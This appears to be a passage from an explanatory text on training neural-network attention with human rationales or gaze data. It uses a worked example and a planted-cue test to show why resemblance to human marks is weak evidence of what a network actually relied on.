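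It is still hard to predict when human guidance will make a model better. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested the natural guess that human marks help more if the model can predict the label from them alone, but the results did not confirm this. There are similar doubts about eye-movement data. When Zhao and colleagues added the prediction of fixation counts as a second task, the F1 score on ZuCo rose from 65.92 to 68.71. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, shuffled the gaze recordings as a control, so that they belonged to the wrong examples. Resemblance to human gaze fell almost to zero, but accuracy was 55.8 per cent, against 55.9 with the correct recordings. A gain from gaze data is therefore more convincing if shuffled data fail to produce it.

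### Why a trained resemblance is weaker evidence

Suppose a map has "dreadful" as its darkest word, and the question is whether the network relied on it. In this invented example, each network relies on "dreadful" in 100 reviews and on something else in another 100:

| | Darkest when the network relies on it | Darkest when it relies on something else | Chance that a dark "dreadful" was relied on |
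|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 73% |
| Attention trained on human marks | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 51% |

Before seeing the map, the chance that the network used "dreadful" is 50 per cent. The ordinary map raises it to 73 per cent, because the word is dark much more often when it matters. The trained map leaves the chance almost unchanged, because people nearly always mark "dreadful" and so the training made it dark whether or not the network used it. Mohankumar and colleagues' annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's maps, but their preference is similarly limited as evidence of what the network used, even though that network was not trained on human marks.

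A network can also satisfy the penalty and still use a spurious cue. For example, if most of the negative reviews in the training data come from a branch in Tucson, the network may learn to treat "Tucson" as a bad sign. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "dreadful" can carry information from "Tucson" earlier in the sentence. Training can then move all of the attention to "dreadful" while the prediction still depends on "Tucson". In a transformer, a penalty on the last layer doesn't prevent earlier layers from carrying that information to "dreadful".

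Anyone who trains attention on human marks can plant a cue to test whether the training hides it from the heatmap without removing it from the model. They add a neutral word to most of the negative training reviews, train the network once with the human marks and once without, and then delete the word from new reviews that contain it. The training has hidden the cue if the deletion changes both networks' predictions by the same amount but only the heatmap from the network trained without the marks highlighted the word.
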